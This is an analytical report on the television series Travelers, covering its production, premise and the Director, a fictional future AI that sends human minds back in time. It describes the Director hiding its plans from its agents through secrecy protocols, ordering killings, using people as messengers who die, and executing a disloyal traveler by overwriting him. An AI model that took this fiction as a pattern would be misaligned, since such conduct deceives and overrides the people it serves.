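# The Director in Travelers: a future AI that secretly rewrites history

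## What is Travelers, and who is the Director?

*Travelers* is a science fiction television series that ran for 34 episodes over three seasons, from October 2016 to December 2018. Its creator is Brad Wright, a Canadian writer and producer who co-created *Stargate SG-1*. In the series, an artificial intelligence called the Director exists in a ruined world several centuries from now and sends human minds back into the bodies of people living in the early twenty-first century. These travelers carry out secret missions to stop civilisation from collapsing. The rest of this report reveals the full plot, including the ending.

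### Production

Wright developed the series with other Canadian writers at the Canadian Film Centre. Peacock Alley Entertainment produced it in Vancouver for the Canadian channel Showcase and for Netflix. Showcase aired the first two seasons weekly, and Netflix released them in other countries. Netflix continued the series without Showcase for a third season, released all ten episodes on 14 December 2018, and cancelled the series seven weeks later.

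Eric McCormack, the lead actor and a producer, broke the news of the cancellation on 1 February 2019 in a video quoted in TVLine's *Travelers Cancelled After 3 Seasons* (2019): "Travelers Program 1, as we call it, is complete." The phrase alludes to the last scene, in which the Director abandons its first attempt to repair history and begins a second. Nobody has filmed that second attempt. In a question session with fans, excerpted in The Companion's *Brad Wright on Amazon's New Stargate* (2022), Wright said that he and the producer Carrie Mudd had tried to continue the series, but he doubted that its audience had ever been big enough to bring Netflix back. Still, Playback, a Canadian trade publication, placed the series among Netflix's ten most binged shows of 2017.

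### The world the travelers come from

Almost everything on screen happens in the present. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2* (2018), a review of the show, reports that the showrunners did not intend to show the future, reasoning that the travelers are trapped in the twenty-first century. The review calls this a cop-out. The travelers are also forbidden to discuss where they came from, so viewers learn about the future from passing remarks. TV Tropes' *Travelers* has the fullest collection of these remarks. Because fans write and edit the page, it is good on small details but less reliable on how they fit together.

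Netflix's *Travelers, Starring Eric McCormack and Created and Written By Brad Wright* (2016) gives the official premise, in which "the last surviving humans", hundreds of years from now, discover how to send consciousness back through time. Doux Reviews' *Travelers* puts the distance at 500 years. The survivors live in sealed shelters and breathe recycled air. The characters name only one shelter, Shelter 41, which lay under a thick glacier that crushed it in the original history. When a change to the past saves Shelter 41, the future gains some ten thousand people. According to TV Tropes, that is enough to upset the balance of power among the survivors, so there cannot be many others.

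People in the shelters eat grey porridge, and animals are either extinct or so far out of reach that nobody has seen one. One traveler, who has just arrived in a farmer's body, cries for hours after working out where the bacon in his larder came from. A squad of soldiers on an urgent mission stops to photograph a dog, which some of them insist is a bear. Wright told TV Show Patrol in December 2016 that in the future, travelers refer to each other only by number.

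The cause of the collapse is harder to pin down, partly because the travelers keep changing it. In the first season the main cause is Helios 685, an asteroid that strikes the North Atlantic and sets off wars over what remains. The travelers deflect it in the episode "Helios 685", but the future stays terrible. By the finale, "Protocol Omega", the short explanation is global warming, which leads to famine and plague, then to nuclear war over dwindling resources, and then to a nuclear winter. Because no single change could prevent a disaster with so many causes, the Director has the Grand Plan, its whole programme of changes to history. Thousands of travelers carry it out one mission at a time, seldom knowing a mission's purpose.

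### The Director

For most of the first season, the travelers talk about the Director without explaining what it is. In an interview in *Tag Archives*, a collection of pieces on Wright from the Canadian television site TV, Eh?, a cast member says the name makes the Director sound like God, and then it turns out to be an AI. By "Grace", the last episode of that season, it is clear that the Director is a program written by people and running on a quantum computer. One of its programmers, Traveler 0027, has by then arrived in the body of Grace Day, a school counsellor.

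From the future, the Director monitors how history changes, decides which events to alter next, chooses whom to send and into which bodies, and issues the orders. It also governs what remains of human society, which TV Tropes describes as completely dependent on it for survival. It can condemn a disloyal traveler to death, as it does in "Donner". Some of the people it is trying to save, known as the Faction, come to reject its rule.

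Mind Matters' *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God* (2019), a review from a centre that promotes belief in human exceptionalism, read the series as worship of AI. Its main evidence is a story told in "Ilsa", the first episode of the third season. Years earlier, the director of the FBI sat with his daughter as she was dying of cancer. The Director spoke through the girl, offered to save her in return for a favour it would ask for later, and cured her. The reviewer is right that the scene gives a machine the part that people usually give to God. But other episodes show limits to the Director's power. In "U235" it has lost its power supply and is helpless until its agents in the present leave a replacement for people in the future to find. Wright's own view of AI was more moderate. "I'm not as afraid of AI as some people are," he said before the third season, in an interview for Yeo's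 Toronto Star article *'Travelers' Wears Its Canadian Heart on Its Sleeve*. He thought AI was potentially dangerous but also very useful if used smartly.

### Hosts and overwriting

The Director sends only a traveler's mind back in time, into a host, a present-day person whose time and place of death appear in the historical record. The transfer normally happens moments before that death. In a process called overwriting, the traveler's mind permanently replaces the host's, causing the host visible agony. The traveler then escapes whatever was about to kill the host and lives on under the host's name, with no way home.

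The first episode demonstrates the procedure on Grant MacLaren, an FBI special agent who has seemed to be its hero. He tracks down four strangers who have been communicating in secret. They tell him that they come from the future and that he was supposed to die that night. One of them, Trevor, has just saved him from that death and patiently explains everything. TV Tropes points out that the explanation is meant to keep MacLaren occupied until a fifth traveler takes his body.

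According to Doux Reviews, overwriting doesn't shorten the life of anyone in the present, because the Director, "being moral", picks people who are about to die. Wright told TV Show Patrol that every one of those people "did actually die". The two descriptions agree as long as the recorded death was going to happen anyway. But Trevor had already prevented MacLaren's recorded death, so the overwriting killed MacLaren.

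*Unexpected Destinations* (Critics at Large, 2016), written after three episodes, considers whether the transfer requires a dying host or the travelers choose the dying out of conscience, and suggests it is conscience. Later episodes support this. In "Donner" the Director overwrites one of its own travelers as a punishment, and in "Marcy" Traveler 0027 takes Grace Day's body after Grace has already missed the accident that should have killed her. The transfer works on anyone whose position the sender knows, so sparing people with years left to live is a policy, and the Director can make exceptions to it.

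### MacLaren's team

Travelers usually work in teams of five. McCormack, in Den of Geek's *Travelers*, observed that nothing links the central team's hosts except the date and the city of their deaths. Every team has a leader, a doctor and a historian, who has memorised the record of the period in great detail. The central team also has an engineer and a tactician.

| Name in the present | Traveler number | Role | Host | Recorded death |
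|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant MacLaren | 3468 | Leader | Married FBI special agent | On duty, in pursuit of a murderer |
| Marcy Warton | 3569 | Medic | Intellectually disabled woman who cleans at a library | Assault by a gang |
| Carly Shannon | 3465 | Tactician | Single mother of a baby boy | Violence by the boy's father |
| Trevor Holden | 0115 | Engineer | High-school athlete | Head injury in a cage fight |
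| Philip Pearson | 3326 | Historian | College student addicted to heroin | Overdose |

MacLaren is the obvious choice of host because an FBI agent has access and information, which is also why Wright wanted one at the centre of the series. MacLaren lives with his host's wife, Kat, who cannot know that her husband is gone. Trevor has a seventeen-year-old body and one of the oldest minds any human has ever had. Carly has to keep custody of a child whose father, Jeff Conniker, is a violent policeman. Marcy depends on a social worker, David Mailer, who sees at once that she has changed and later falls in love with the person she has become. Wright called the series "a character drama wrapped in a sci-fi conceit", and much of what it reveals about the Director comes through these households, where people live with the results of orders they have never heard.

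### A permanent and partly false record

Wright gave much the same account of the idea's origin in every interview. It began with social media, and in particular, he told Yeo, with his daughters' posts, which would still exist in hundreds of years. The fullest version is in The Televixen's *Travelers Creator and Showrunner Brad Wright Talks Casting and Storytelling*, from December 2017, where he described combining two thoughts. People were leaving a permanent record of themselves, and the untrue parts of it would last as long as the true ones. Computers were also logging exactly when events happened, which suggested a form of time travel that aims at one precise spot. In TheWrap's *'Travelers' Star Eric McCormack on How Social Media Inspired the Show*, McCormack connected the idea to history, saying that a few winners used to write it and now everybody writes it all the time, with no guarantee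 of accuracy.

The Director relies on that record, so it can know to the second where a person was and still be quite wrong about who they were.

Wright told TV Show Patrol that Marcy's invented social media profile is "exactly where the whole idea came from". Before the story begins, David helps Marcy make the profile as an exercise to teach her about the world, and the two of them make up its contents. According to the fan-written Travelers Wiki, the profile describes Marcy, a library cleaner, as a librarian, and David as a reporter she met while he was researching a newspaper story. Centuries later, the Director relies on the profile as the evidence of her life and sends a doctor into her body.

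The mistake nearly kills the medic. Her injured brain can't support the new mind, so she begins to have seizures, and by the episode "Marcy" she is dying. Traveler 0027, who in the future was in charge of researching social media and identifying hosts, regrets having missed the problem. Her remedy is to reload the medic's original mind into the parts of the brain that still work, which means erasing every memory the medic has formed in the twenty-first century, including those of David.

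The Director also chose Philip's host based on a false record. The host's family had arranged for the official record to say that he died the first time he tried drugs, so the Director put the team's historian into the body of an established addict. Neither this record nor the earlier one was meant to deceive a future intelligence. One came from a lesson and the other from a family's wish to protect a name, but they led the Director to choose unsuitable hosts for two of the team's five members.

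### The three seasons

In the first season, the travelers deflect Helios 685 and slowly discover that the future has changed but not improved. The season ends with contradictory orders, assassins and an FBI raid. In the second, the Faction spreads a plague, and the team hunts Traveler 001, the first person sent back, who has been hiding since 2001 and finally exposes them. In the third, the travelers work under FBI oversight until the Faction's nuclear attacks wreck the programme, and MacLaren goes back to 2001 to warn the Director that the programme will fail.

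## How does the Director watch the past and act on it?

The Director relies on records that have survived into its own time, since it has no live view of the events it wants to change. After each mission it rereads them, because it can learn what its agents achieved only from changes in the records.

### From a recorded death to a changed record

A mission that needs a new traveler starts with a recorded death. The record must provide a TELL, which is the time, elevation, latitude and longitude at which the host died. The Director sends the traveler's mind to that time and place. Phones are its best source for a TELL because, as Metawitches notes, each has a camera, a microphone for recognising voices and a GPS receiver for fixing a position. The Director picks a host who can reach the right place in time and sends a traveler, who carries out the mission. If the mission changes history, the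 records that reach the future change too. The Director reads the new records, decides what still needs correcting and begins again.

Each team's historian memorises a small part of the historical record. Philip knows the death dates of hundreds of possible hosts, according to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 3* (2016), and in "Aleksander" he writes their names and TELLs up at the team's base. His knowledge becomes outdated as the travelers change history. By "Donner", the results he bets on no longer quite match the ones he memorised, which is why historians receive secret updates.

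In the third-season episode "Archive", the Director has to correct a result of its own earlier success. When the travelers deflected Helios 685, they saved many people who had died in the original history, including two physicists, Samantha Burns and Amanda Myers. In the new history, the two are eleven months from patenting a "singularity engine", which draws power from a spinning black hole. Twenty years later, the technology causes a burst of gamma rays that kills 1.4 billion people within hours. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 8* (2019) recounts that a journal has just accepted the physicists' paper, and that almost nobody in any century can follow the mathematics. The Director sends Traveler 7189, who can, into the body of Andrew Graham, a paramedic about to die in a burning truck. Traveler 7189 shows Burns that the burst lies outside the limits of her model, and she agrees that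 they can't publish.

The mission works, but the Director has chosen a bad host. Graham was a serial killer who had eaten part of his latest victim. In the history that the Director read, the fire destroyed the evidence along with him. Traveler 7189 escapes the fire, as he trained to do, with the evidence still in his stomach, and he goes to jail for the murders. People had put false information about Marcy and Philip into the record, whereas Graham's crimes were missing from it and came to light only because the Director intervened.

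Something similar happens in "Ilsa" to Traveler 5069, whose host's death was recorded as the suicide of an unidentified man. Without the man's name, the Director could not know that he had schizophrenia. The review site But Why Tho remarked that the inaccuracy of the historical record comes up several times in the third season.

### Archives and blind spots

In a January 2018 discussion below its recap of "17 Minutes" (*Travelers Season 2 Episode 7*, 2018), Metawitches doubted that enough digital records to provide such detail could outlast several centuries, an ice age and the death of most of humanity. An answer came eleven months later in "Archive", where the travelers themselves preserve records for the Director.

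The archive in that episode is a vault the size of a shipping container, hidden in an old roller rink in Seattle. Hundreds of bags of blood hang inside it, and nanites (microscopic machines) have encoded historical information into the blood's DNA. Traveler A-18, an archivist, explains that this is how the future receives new information from the past. If the archive is lost, she says in Metawitches' transcript, "the Director will go blind." Traveler 001 adds that the Director's knowledge of the present has grown this way since the programme began. The Director no longer relies only on records that happened to survive, because its agents can choose what to save. The Faction targets the archives because the Director depends on them for this information.

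Information in an archive reaches the future by sitting in storage for centuries. The Director can read about an event hundreds of years later and send its response to a moment just after the event, so people in the present seem to get an immediate answer.

Traveler 001 has spent years exploiting the gaps in what the Director can see. He won't allow phones near him, and in "Jacob" a dampening field around his house keeps messages out. When his young son strays beyond the field while playing with a dog, a messenger program takes over the boy and orders 001 to stop pursuing MacLaren's team. 001 abandons the house at once. Viewers in the MetaFilter episode discussion *Travelers: Jacob* (2017) weren't sure who had sent the order, since the Faction was also issuing orders at that time.

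Metawitches points out, however, that a rich man who avoids every camera and phone leaves a conspicuous gap in the data, and that Forbes, MacLaren's FBI partner, noticed a farm used by the travelers because it was such a gap. The Director can use a gap to work out roughly where to look, but not to get the coordinates for a transfer.

### The limits on a transfer

The Director's strictest limit is that it can't send a traveler to a moment earlier than the most recent arrival. For example, if one traveler arrives at 12:20 a.m. on 1 January 2019, the next has to arrive after that (*Anyone watch the Netflix series Travelers?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board). The rule applies to every traveler in the programme, so the Director can't respond to a failed mission by sending a better team to the month before.

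A commenter in MetaFilter's *Travelers: 17 Minutes* (2017) pointed out an easy way for an enemy to exploit this, though nobody in the series does so. The Faction could send one last traveler back only five minutes, to a moment still in the future, and the Director would lose access to the entire twenty-first century.

The finale appears to break the rule when MacLaren travels to 2001 and arrives before Traveler 001. According to the Straight Dope thread, going back past the latest arrival takes too much energy from centuries in the future, but MacLaren leaves from only about seventeen years after 2001.

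The Director is also limited by how precisely it can locate a host. A TELL includes elevation, so a person falling through the air normally can't be used as a host, even if the record gives the time and place of death. Living people are even harder to locate. In "Traveler 0027", the Director overwrites a traveler as punishment while MacLaren's team stands in a circle around him, holding up phones. Metawitches suggests that they were in a basement with a weak signal and that the Director needed the phones to locate him.

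### Messengers, texts and Ilsa

The Director can give most orders without sending a new traveler. It takes over a child for a few seconds and speaks through them. This needs no equipment in the present, and it can interrupt a team wherever there is a child. In "Aleksander", a child messenger stops the team on its way to meet a new arrival and tells it to abort. Later in the episode, Philip leads the others on an unauthorised rescue of a kidnapped boy, and the Director speaks through the boy to tell MacLaren that the team is off-mission.

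Adults can carry messages too, but it kills them. In "Hall" the Director speaks to MacLaren through a man whom other travelers have fatally wounded in a shootout. According to the Travelers Wiki, the next team MacLaren meets refuses to believe this, since no adult survives a message. MacLaren explains that the man was already dying and didn't survive it.

An ordinary messenger program recites its message and stops. In "Naomi", after a team fails to prevent a radioactive leak, the Director builds a messenger program that can solve problems. That program refuses to leave the child it occupies.

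The Director sends texts, which harm nobody, when there is no child nearby. At the end of the first season, it texts Trevor an order to destroy the quantum frame. Metawitches wondered why it doesn't text in every emergency. One reason is that a text needs a phone with a signal, and missions often take the team to places with no signal.

None of these methods lets the recipient discuss the order. In "Traveler 0027", however, Grace sits in a booth in a church and talks with the Director, which answers through a series of elderly people, each with a camera on them. If messages kill adults, the Director kills each person it speaks through. Metawitches asked how Grace's words could reach the future in real time, but they may not need to. If a recording of her survives for centuries, the Director can hear her question then and send its answer back to the second after she asked it.

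The third season introduces a less deadly way for the Director to communicate. It can speak through Ilsa, an artificial intelligence built in the present by a scientist, Dr Ivon Teslia. According to Doux Reviews' *travelers season three review* (2018), this finally let the Director communicate directly with traveler teams. But Teslia keeps Ilsa in an "AI box", cut off from the outside world, so a person has to come to the laboratory to talk to the Director and carry its message out.

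Its first attempt to persuade someone this way goes badly. In "Ilsa" the Director tells an FBI agent, Joanne Yates, that it is sorry about her mother's diagnosis, which she has only just learned of. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 1* (2018) quotes its literal reply when she asks who it is, "A sentient multi-zettaflop quantum frame speaking to you from centuries in the future". A zettaflop is a thousand billion billion calculations a second. Yates walks out. The Director then has Teslia text her a prediction of a jet's crash landing, and the next day she sees a newspaper report of the landing, which followed a bird strike. According to MetaFilter, when she returns the Director explains that the crash and the diagnosis are both historical facts to it. It asks her to get her superiors to cancel an assault on traveler teams worldwide.

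They refuse until she repeats what her mother told her the night before. The Director had used her dying mother as a messenger to mention its old bargain with the director of the FBI, which he had never told anyone about. Her mother died as she finished speaking. Ilsa lets the Director argue its case, but the Director still needs a messenger to prove its identity.

| Channel | Can the recipient answer? | What it needs | Cost |
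|---|---|---|---|
| Child messenger | Not normally | A child near the recipient | Brief loss of control for the child |
| Adult messenger | Only if a recording survives | An adult, usually one already dying | The adult's life |
| Text | Not in the cases shown | A phone with a signal | None to the recipient |
| Ilsa | Yes | A visit to Teslia's laboratory | None to the speaker |
| New traveler | Yes, but the traveler answers, not the Director | A host and an exact TELL | The host's mind, and access to all earlier dates |

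The Director doesn't always answer when it can. In "Naomi" it negotiates with the runaway messenger program in Teslia's laboratory. MetaFilter notes that when Grace runs in and asks whether the negotiation worked, the Director stays silent.

### "17 Minutes"

In this second-season episode, the Director has to keep repeating one mission, with less time for each attempt. The Televixen compared it to *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives the same day until he gets it right, though he gets a full day every time and remembers the previous ones.

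MacLaren's team drives to a remote lake to secure a meteorite that is about to fall there and keep it safe until Robert Fraser can find it. He will do so in 2068, after the lake has dried up, and discover a new element in it. Two travelers at the FBI, Wakefield and Callahan, work out together that room-temperature superconductors, a leap in artificial intelligence, the transfer of minds and the Director itself all depend on that element. Minutes before the meteorite lands, gunmen in diving gear come out of the water and kill all five members of MacLaren's team.

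The Director declares Protocol Alpha, which suspends the other protocols until a critical mission is complete. According to Microsoft's store listing for the episode, the location is remote, the window of time is small and only two possible hosts are within range. One of them is Carrie, a skydiver who is about to die in a mid-air collision. She can serve as a host because her group films its jumps and tracks its altitude, which left a record of her elevation.

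Traveler 5001 arrives in Carrie's body in mid-air and avoids the collision. She calls MacLaren, who has no signal, and then asks Wakefield for armed support within 17 minutes, but his nearest team is at least 25 minutes away. After landing, she takes a car from Lars, a friend waiting on the ground, and heads for the lake. A guard who works for Traveler 001 stops her on the road and shoots her as she runs. She reaches the lake moments too late to warn anyone.

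Carrie's camera records all this, and the footage survives. A commenter on MetaFilter points out that each traveler has orders to switch the camera on, and that its footage is the Director's only view of what happened. The Director learns about the guard from the footage, but it can't send Traveler 5002 to the moment when 5001 arrived. Traveler 5002 has to enter slightly later, when 5001 is already in Carrie's body, and the new transfer wipes out 5001's mind.

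The second transfer makes Carrie collide with her brother, Wayne. The collision knocks him unconscious and he falls to his death. Lars runs to Wayne with the car keys, so Traveler 5002 tries to take a parked pickup truck, but a dog inside attacks her. Traveler 5003 uses what the Director learned from both failures. She opens Wayne's parachute for him, lures the dog out with a sandwich from Lars's car and takes a knife that earlier footage had shown in the truck. She stabs the guard in the shoulder and gets to the lake, shouting. MacLaren sees her, but the gunmen kill the team again.

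After that the attempts get worse. Traveler 5004 lands, staggers towards the car and collapses. Traveler 5005 can't stand up. She tells Lars that the host has been under too much strain and begs him to go to the lake, but he has no idea what she means. Traveler 5006 dies before she can open the parachute, and a screen lists 5007 only as a failure. Metawitches counts six attempts with Carrie, but there are seven by traveler number.

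Each traveler must arrive later than the last, so each has less time to prevent the ambush. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the new information makes up for the lost time and any further damage to the host. It roughly did for the first three attempts. By the fourth, the main obstacle was the damage to Carrie's body, which more footage couldn't repair.

Metawitches and a viewer in the Straight Dope thread asked why such an intelligent machine kept using her. The shortage of hosts partly explains this, and 5003 had come close. But 5004's collapse should have been enough warning. The Director learned little from the next three transfers, in which three more travelers died, and each pushed back the earliest moment it could send anyone into Wayne.

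These failures also suggest that the Director can't see very far into timelines that haven't happened. A participant in the Straight Dope thread proposes that it can predict what might happen, but doesn't know until the event becomes historical fact. That fits the episode better than Metawitches' suspicion that the Director views alternative timelines directly. Direct viewing would explain its command of detail, but then it wouldn't have needed to let a dog attack someone to learn about the dog.

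Viewers also noticed a paradox, since without the meteorite there would be no Director to send a rescue. One MetaFilter commenter proposed that changes to history take time to reach the future, which gives the Director a short time to act. Another objected that the Director can't learn that an attempt has failed until the consequences reach it. A simpler explanation is that the ambush endangered Fraser's discovery without preventing it. The Director reads the footage after each massacre, so it must still exist in the future that follows.

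The Director's failure to warn the team earlier is harder to explain. Carrie and MacLaren had filled up their cars at the same gas station that morning. Metawitches notes that using Carrie as a messenger there would have killed her and might have delayed the team. Sending a new traveler might have worked better, unless another had since arrived somewhere in the world, which would have put that moment out of the Director's reach. That is plausible with thousands of travelers in the programme, but it is a viewer's explanation rather than the show's.

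For the eighth attempt, the Director changes host. Traveler 5008 enters Wayne, who is now falling to his death. It is unclear whether Wayne was always available. Microsoft's count of two possible hosts suggests that he was, but the Straight Dope thread argues that he became one only because a transfer into Carrie caused the collision that killed him. Traveler 5008 takes a motorcycle from the pickup and leaves the road when he sees the guard. The guard chases him, shooting the driver of a logging truck that is in the way. He then catches up with 5008 and shoots him before he can warn the team, and the gunmen kill the whole team again.

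This time the failure has created a new host. The truck driver had no recorded death that day until the Director's attempts led the guard to kill him. His death now has a TELL, close to the lake and later than 5008's arrival. Traveler 5009 enters the driver, kills the guard and reaches the lake in time to warn the team. When 5008 runs out of the woods, the gunmen wound him, but the team and 5009 shoot back and kill them. The meteorite lands, and 5009 tells MacLaren that he has brought the team's next mission.

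Each traveler sent into Carrie had erased the one before, so the Director could never have two of them working at once. Traveler 5009 arrived in a different body, so 5008 could carry on. This let the Director keep an attempt that had nearly worked and send help for the part that had failed.

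## What do the protocols demand, and what do they hide?

In "17 Minutes" the Director suspended the protocols, the rules that normally bind every traveler. There are six ordinary protocols, another that only historians know, and at least three for emergencies. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 9* (2018) and TV Tropes' *Series / Travelers* both list the ordinary ones and agree on their substance, but sometimes word them differently. According to TV Tropes, the protocols exist to limit accidental changes to history. Most of them also limit what a traveler can find out.

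### Protocols 1 to 5

Protocol 1 is "The mission comes first." The Director chooses missions for effects that may be decades away and that nobody on the spot can see, so the rule settles in advance any conflict between an order and what a traveler sees, such as a bystander or teammate in danger. Because travelers must put the mission first whatever its purpose, they have no practical need to know that purpose.

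Protocol 2, "Leave the future in the past", tells travelers not to jeopardise their cover. That explains why they keep quiet around outsiders, but the rule also forbids them to discuss the future with each other. Traveler 0027, the programmer in Grace Day's body, wrote the rule and defends it in the episode "Traveler 0027". She argues, in a transcript in Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 8* (2018), that if teams knew about every change in the future, "completion rates of our missions would drop exponentially", because operatives would be too afraid of what their actions might do to the people they left behind. The fear is reasonable, since a successful mission rewrites the world those people live in.

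The rule also hides the results of missions. Someone who left the future before a change remembers a different history from someone who left after it. MacLaren's team, for example, remembers the collapse of Shelter 41, whereas later arrivals come from a future in which it survived. Two such travelers could compare memories to work out what the Director's changes had done, but Protocol 2 forbids that conversation.

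Protocol 3 is "Don't take a life. Don't save a life. Unless otherwise directed." Every unplanned death or rescue makes the historical record less accurate, and a rescue can also deprive the Director of a host. The last three words allow the Director to order killings, so the rule isn't a moral ban on them. In "Bishop" a traveler living as a cabinet secretary's wife pushes him to his death on the Director's orders. In "Protocol 3" the Director orders MacLaren to kill a boy named Aleksander. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 3* (2018) recalls that the Director had earlier told the team to leave the boy to die. The rule stops travelers from deciding for themselves who should live. Some follow it even when it can no longer serve a purpose. TV Tropes points out that in "Helios 685" the soldiers guarding the laser avoid killing their attackers, although an antimatter explosion is about to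 destroy the whole building.

Protocol 4 is "Do not reproduce." The host should be dead, so any child of the host appears in no record, and that child's descendants would change history further. A child also gives a traveler someone to put before the mission. MacLaren breaks this rule with his host's wife, Kat, and in "Update" the pregnancy goes wrong. Rick Hall, the leader of another team, enters her hospital room in a mask and scrubs and injects something into her drip. Kat's heart stops, and the doctors save her but not the baby.

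MacLaren assumes Hall has killed the child. Hall explains that the Director sent him with a drug from the future to dissolve a clot that would have killed both mother and baby. Marcy agrees that nobody could have saved the baby. Hall then blames MacLaren for breaking Protocol 4, and MacLaren replies that Kat wanted a baby more than anything. The Director knew about the danger in time to send Hall, but nobody warned MacLaren.

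Protocol 5 is "In the absence of direction, resume your host's life." Travelers who keep their hosts' jobs and families attract less attention and disturb less history. According to TV Tropes, Protocol 5 requires MacLaren to act as Kat's husband, while Protocol 2 requires him to give up Carly, who seems to have been his partner in the future.

In "Update" Trevor reads Protocol 5 more loosely. He argues that it covers exposing the football coach who sexually abused his host, because the abuse is part of the life he has taken over. Philip warns him against giving himself another mission, but then helps him release the evidence.

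Under Protocol 5, travelers must carry on with their hosts' lives when they receive no orders, whether the Director has none to give or can't give any. This weakness appears in the second season, when the Director goes offline and the Faction uses the opportunity to send its own people back.

### How Protocol 6 keeps the teams apart

Metawitches gives Protocol 6 as an instruction for traveler teams to stay apart "unless instructed otherwise". TV Tropes gives it as a ban on communication between teams, including over the deep web, except in extreme emergencies. Travelers could decide for themselves that an emergency justified contact under the TV Tropes wording, whereas only the Director could decide that under the Metawitches wording. The episode "Hall" fits the stricter Metawitches version, since MacLaren's team meets Hall's only after a messenger sends it there.

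The rule has an obvious security purpose, since captured travelers can't betray teams they have never met or missions they have never heard of. In "Room 101", for example, kidnappers hold four members of MacLaren's team and interrogate them about the future.

The same separation stops honest agents from seeing the whole plan. One team may steal an object, another deliver it and a third use it years later, each knowing only its own part. According to TV Tropes, viewers learn only that the mission interrupted by the kidnapping needed two full teams and a helicopter, and that the Faction wanted it to fail.

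Separation also hides disagreement. In "Hall", the gunfight that MacLaren witnesses as an FBI agent is between two teams of travelers. The Director had ordered Hall's team to exchange a device with a Russian team, which tried to steal it. MacLaren asks why travelers would betray a mission. In Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 12*, which also collects earlier recaps, the more experienced team answers, "You must be new." Hall's team already knew that travelers sometimes turn on each other, but MacLaren's team had worked for weeks without finding out.

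When travelers do compare orders, they can learn something important. In "Grace", Boyd, a traveler from outside the team, reveals she has received a suspicious order to kill MacLaren, and Carly admits she got the same one.

### Alpha, Epsilon and Omega

Three special protocols override the ordinary rules.

| Protocol | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | An order from the Director | Suspends all other protocols until travelers complete a critical mission |
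| Epsilon | A threat to an archive, with no order needed | Makes travelers drop every other mission and protocol to save the archive |
| Omega | An order from the Director | Ends the Director's involvement in this history and revokes every protocol for good |

According to TV Tropes, a traveler acting under Alpha can also give orders to other travelers at will, which removes the barrier between teams until the emergency ends. Epsilon lets travelers abandon a mission without asking. The Director can declare Omega either because it has repaired the future or because it considers the future beyond repair. The order doesn't specify which, so when it comes in "David", the team has to work out that the plan has failed.

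### Protocol 2H and "Update"

Historians have an extra rule, Protocol 2H, which Philip learns about only when he needs it. History has changed so much by "Traveler 0027" that the team's investments collapse overnight. Philip tests what he remembers and finds he is wrong about 90% of the time. In the next episode, "Update", the Director summons him to a session that will replace his outdated knowledge.

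The session takes place in a nearly empty cinema. Philip picks up a bag and finds the seat marked with his traveler number. A woman near him says this is her second update, and points out a man who is there for his third and looks full of dread. An archivist, Traveler A-26, explains the contents of the bag. The historians must take two green pills straight after the session to correct chemical imbalances in the brain. The yellow pills are for later, when they may start to see "projections", or scenes from alternate timelines. These pills help them perceive one timeline at a time.

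A-26 then states Protocol 2H, which forbids historians to discuss the update with anyone, ever. The update will contain what each team needs for its part in the Grand Plan, such as possible hosts and investments. It may also reveal the futures of teammates, loved ones and the historians themselves, which A-26 calls "a burden you will have to carry with you". It omits the date of each historian's own death. Baroque music plays while code flashes on the screen in several colours. Soon the historians, including Philip, are weeping.

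Philip immediately uses the new information to send Carly to cash an $86,000 lottery ticket and to give Marcy the winning numbers for a $62,000 prize. He tells them that a messenger brought him a very detailed message because the Director had seen that the team was in trouble. Metawitches considers this technically not quite a lie. The Director did supply the information, but Philip is hiding how he got it and how much more he knows. Since the rule binds every historian, every historian who receives an update deceives the rest of the team, including the leader.

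Keeping the secret soon affects Philip's friendships. He asks Carly how things are going with Jeff. Metawitches infers that Philip knows Jeff will become violent again. Carly doesn't know why he is asking and wonders whether he is attracted to her.

Trevor has persuaded his friend Kyle, whom the coach also abused, to go with him to report the abuse. Kyle gets drunk instead and drives recklessly until a new traveler overwrites him at an intersection. When Trevor tells Philip, he already knows, because Kyle was a candidate host. Philip also knows that the coach will get caught, but not for a long time. He can't discuss any of this with his team, and at a meeting of his addiction support group he imagines confessing it.

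The episode ends with Philip's first projection. He looks up from the television and sees his teammates across the room, consoling MacLaren. They fade away as he walks towards them, and he hurriedly takes some of the yellow pills. Metawitches asks whether the pills are addictive, whether they have side effects and what an overdose would do. These are reasonable questions about a man recovering from heroin addiction, and the archivist's instructions don't answer them.

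In the third season, Philip throws the pills away. By "Archive", he sees three Trevors doing different things as he crosses the garage, and he bumps into his desk. A fourth Trevor, the real one, asks how he expects to manage on a mission when he can't cross a room. Trevor had at first encouraged him to stop taking the pills, but now wants him to start again. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* (2019) describes the opening scene of the finale, in which Philip watches the whole team laugh at a story David is telling over a meal. In Philip's own timeline, David has just died.

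During a later update, in the episode "Philip", one historian dies and the Director immediately sends Traveler 5782 into the body. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 6* (2018) describes the archivist welcoming the newcomer as though this were normal, without acknowledging the death. Metawitches blames the update for killing the historian.

These sessions also bring members of many teams together in one room, which Protocol 6 is meant to prevent. The Faction exploits this in "Philip" by kidnapping all the historians at once.

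### Overwriting as punishment

The Director enforces the rules through other travelers, who can be anywhere. TV Tropes' *Recap / Travelers S 1 E 08 Donner* details the clearest case. Aaron Donner, a religious extremist, is about to bomb a building where three women perform on webcams. The Director sends travelers into the women and a fourth, Traveler 4022, into Donner to defuse the bomb. It explodes anyway, killing the travelers in the women, but Donner's body survives.

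MacLaren, who investigates the bombing for the FBI, doesn't know whether 4022 arrived, because transfers sometimes misfire and leave the host's own mind in place. With the cameras off, he tries to get the prisoner to admit to being a traveler, but the man reveals nothing. When MacLaren's partner joins them, the prisoner talks like a fanatic who believes the women deserved to die.

Afterwards, the prisoner tells his lawyer what MacLaren said in private and gets a hearing with the district attorney. He reveals that he is a traveler and offers to expose the programme in return for a peaceful life in witness protection. Everyone else in the room turns out to be a traveler too. The hearing becomes his trial for treason, and he confesses that he couldn't defuse the bomb and that his whole team died. They find him guilty, and the Director immediately overwrites him with Traveler 4024.

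TV, eh?'s *A horrible sacrifice is made on Travelers* (2016) confirms that the room was full of travelers, but describes the overwriting as a reboot after a failed transfer. By 4022's own account, his transfer had worked, so this was an execution. According to TV Tropes, the hearing was an effective trap because a traveler who told his story there would be confessing to his own side, while the original bomber would only have looked foolish telling it.

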